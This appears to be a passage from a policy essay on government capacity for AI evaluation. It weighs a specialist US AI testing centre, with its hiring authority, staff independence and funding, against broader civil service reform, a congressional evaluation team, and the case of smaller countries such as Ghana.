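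Those rules have already hurt AI work in the United States, where the 2025 dismissals fell heavily on recently hired AI specialists. Winter and Bullock also blame an outdated hiring process and private salaries that can be orders of magnitude higher than public ones. A centre that offered competitive pay could still lose an applicant who had to wait nine months for a decision.

But a government can often solve these problems for one body without solving them across government. Congress could let the centre hire experts directly, pay them more and employ as many as its budget allowed. Winter and Bullock also suggest changing the Intergovernmental Personnel Act so that federal agencies could borrow AI experts from private companies. Those experts would have to stay out of decisions about their own employers, which could be difficult when only a few companies build the most advanced models.

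Granting such exceptions is much faster than rewriting the rules for two million federal workers, but it can weaken other agencies if their best technical staff leave for the exempt one. For example, a testing centre might warn that a model could disrupt hospitals when the health department no longer has anyone who understands the warning.

Making an exception for independence is harder. A director with a protected term needs courts that will enforce the protection and a legislature that objects when the president ignores it. A company that thinks an order to halt its model is unlawful needs a court that can hear the case within days and judges who can understand the technical evidence. Congress also has to approve the centre's budget every year, and one unrelated disagreement can delay it.

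Congress could avoid some of these problems by creating its own team of AI evaluators. The Government Accountability Office already works for Congress, and in 2026 it published critical reports about the administration's staff cuts, while CAISI has stopped releasing its reports on AI models. The president could not quietly tell a congressional team to report to the White House. But the team could not order companies to do anything, and they might refuse it access unless a law required them to cooperate.

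For the United States, a specialist AI body seems the better first investment, provided Congress also enacts the parts of general reform that the body most depends on. Congress could give it hiring authority and several years of funding within a year. Legal protection for the director and a duty to publish matter just as much, because a well-staffed body that reports only to the president would make the president better informed than everyone else. Wider civil service reform can continue alongside this, but the new body shouldn't have to wait for it.

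In most countries, improving ordinary government may be the most useful way to prepare for AI. An evaluation institute in Ghana, for example, would have no leading AI company to inspect, and foreign companies would have little reason to give it early access to their models. Ghana could instead use test results from Britain and other countries that agreed to share them. It would still need procurement officials who could understand those results, regulators who could act on them and courts that could stop a ministry from misusing the systems it bought.
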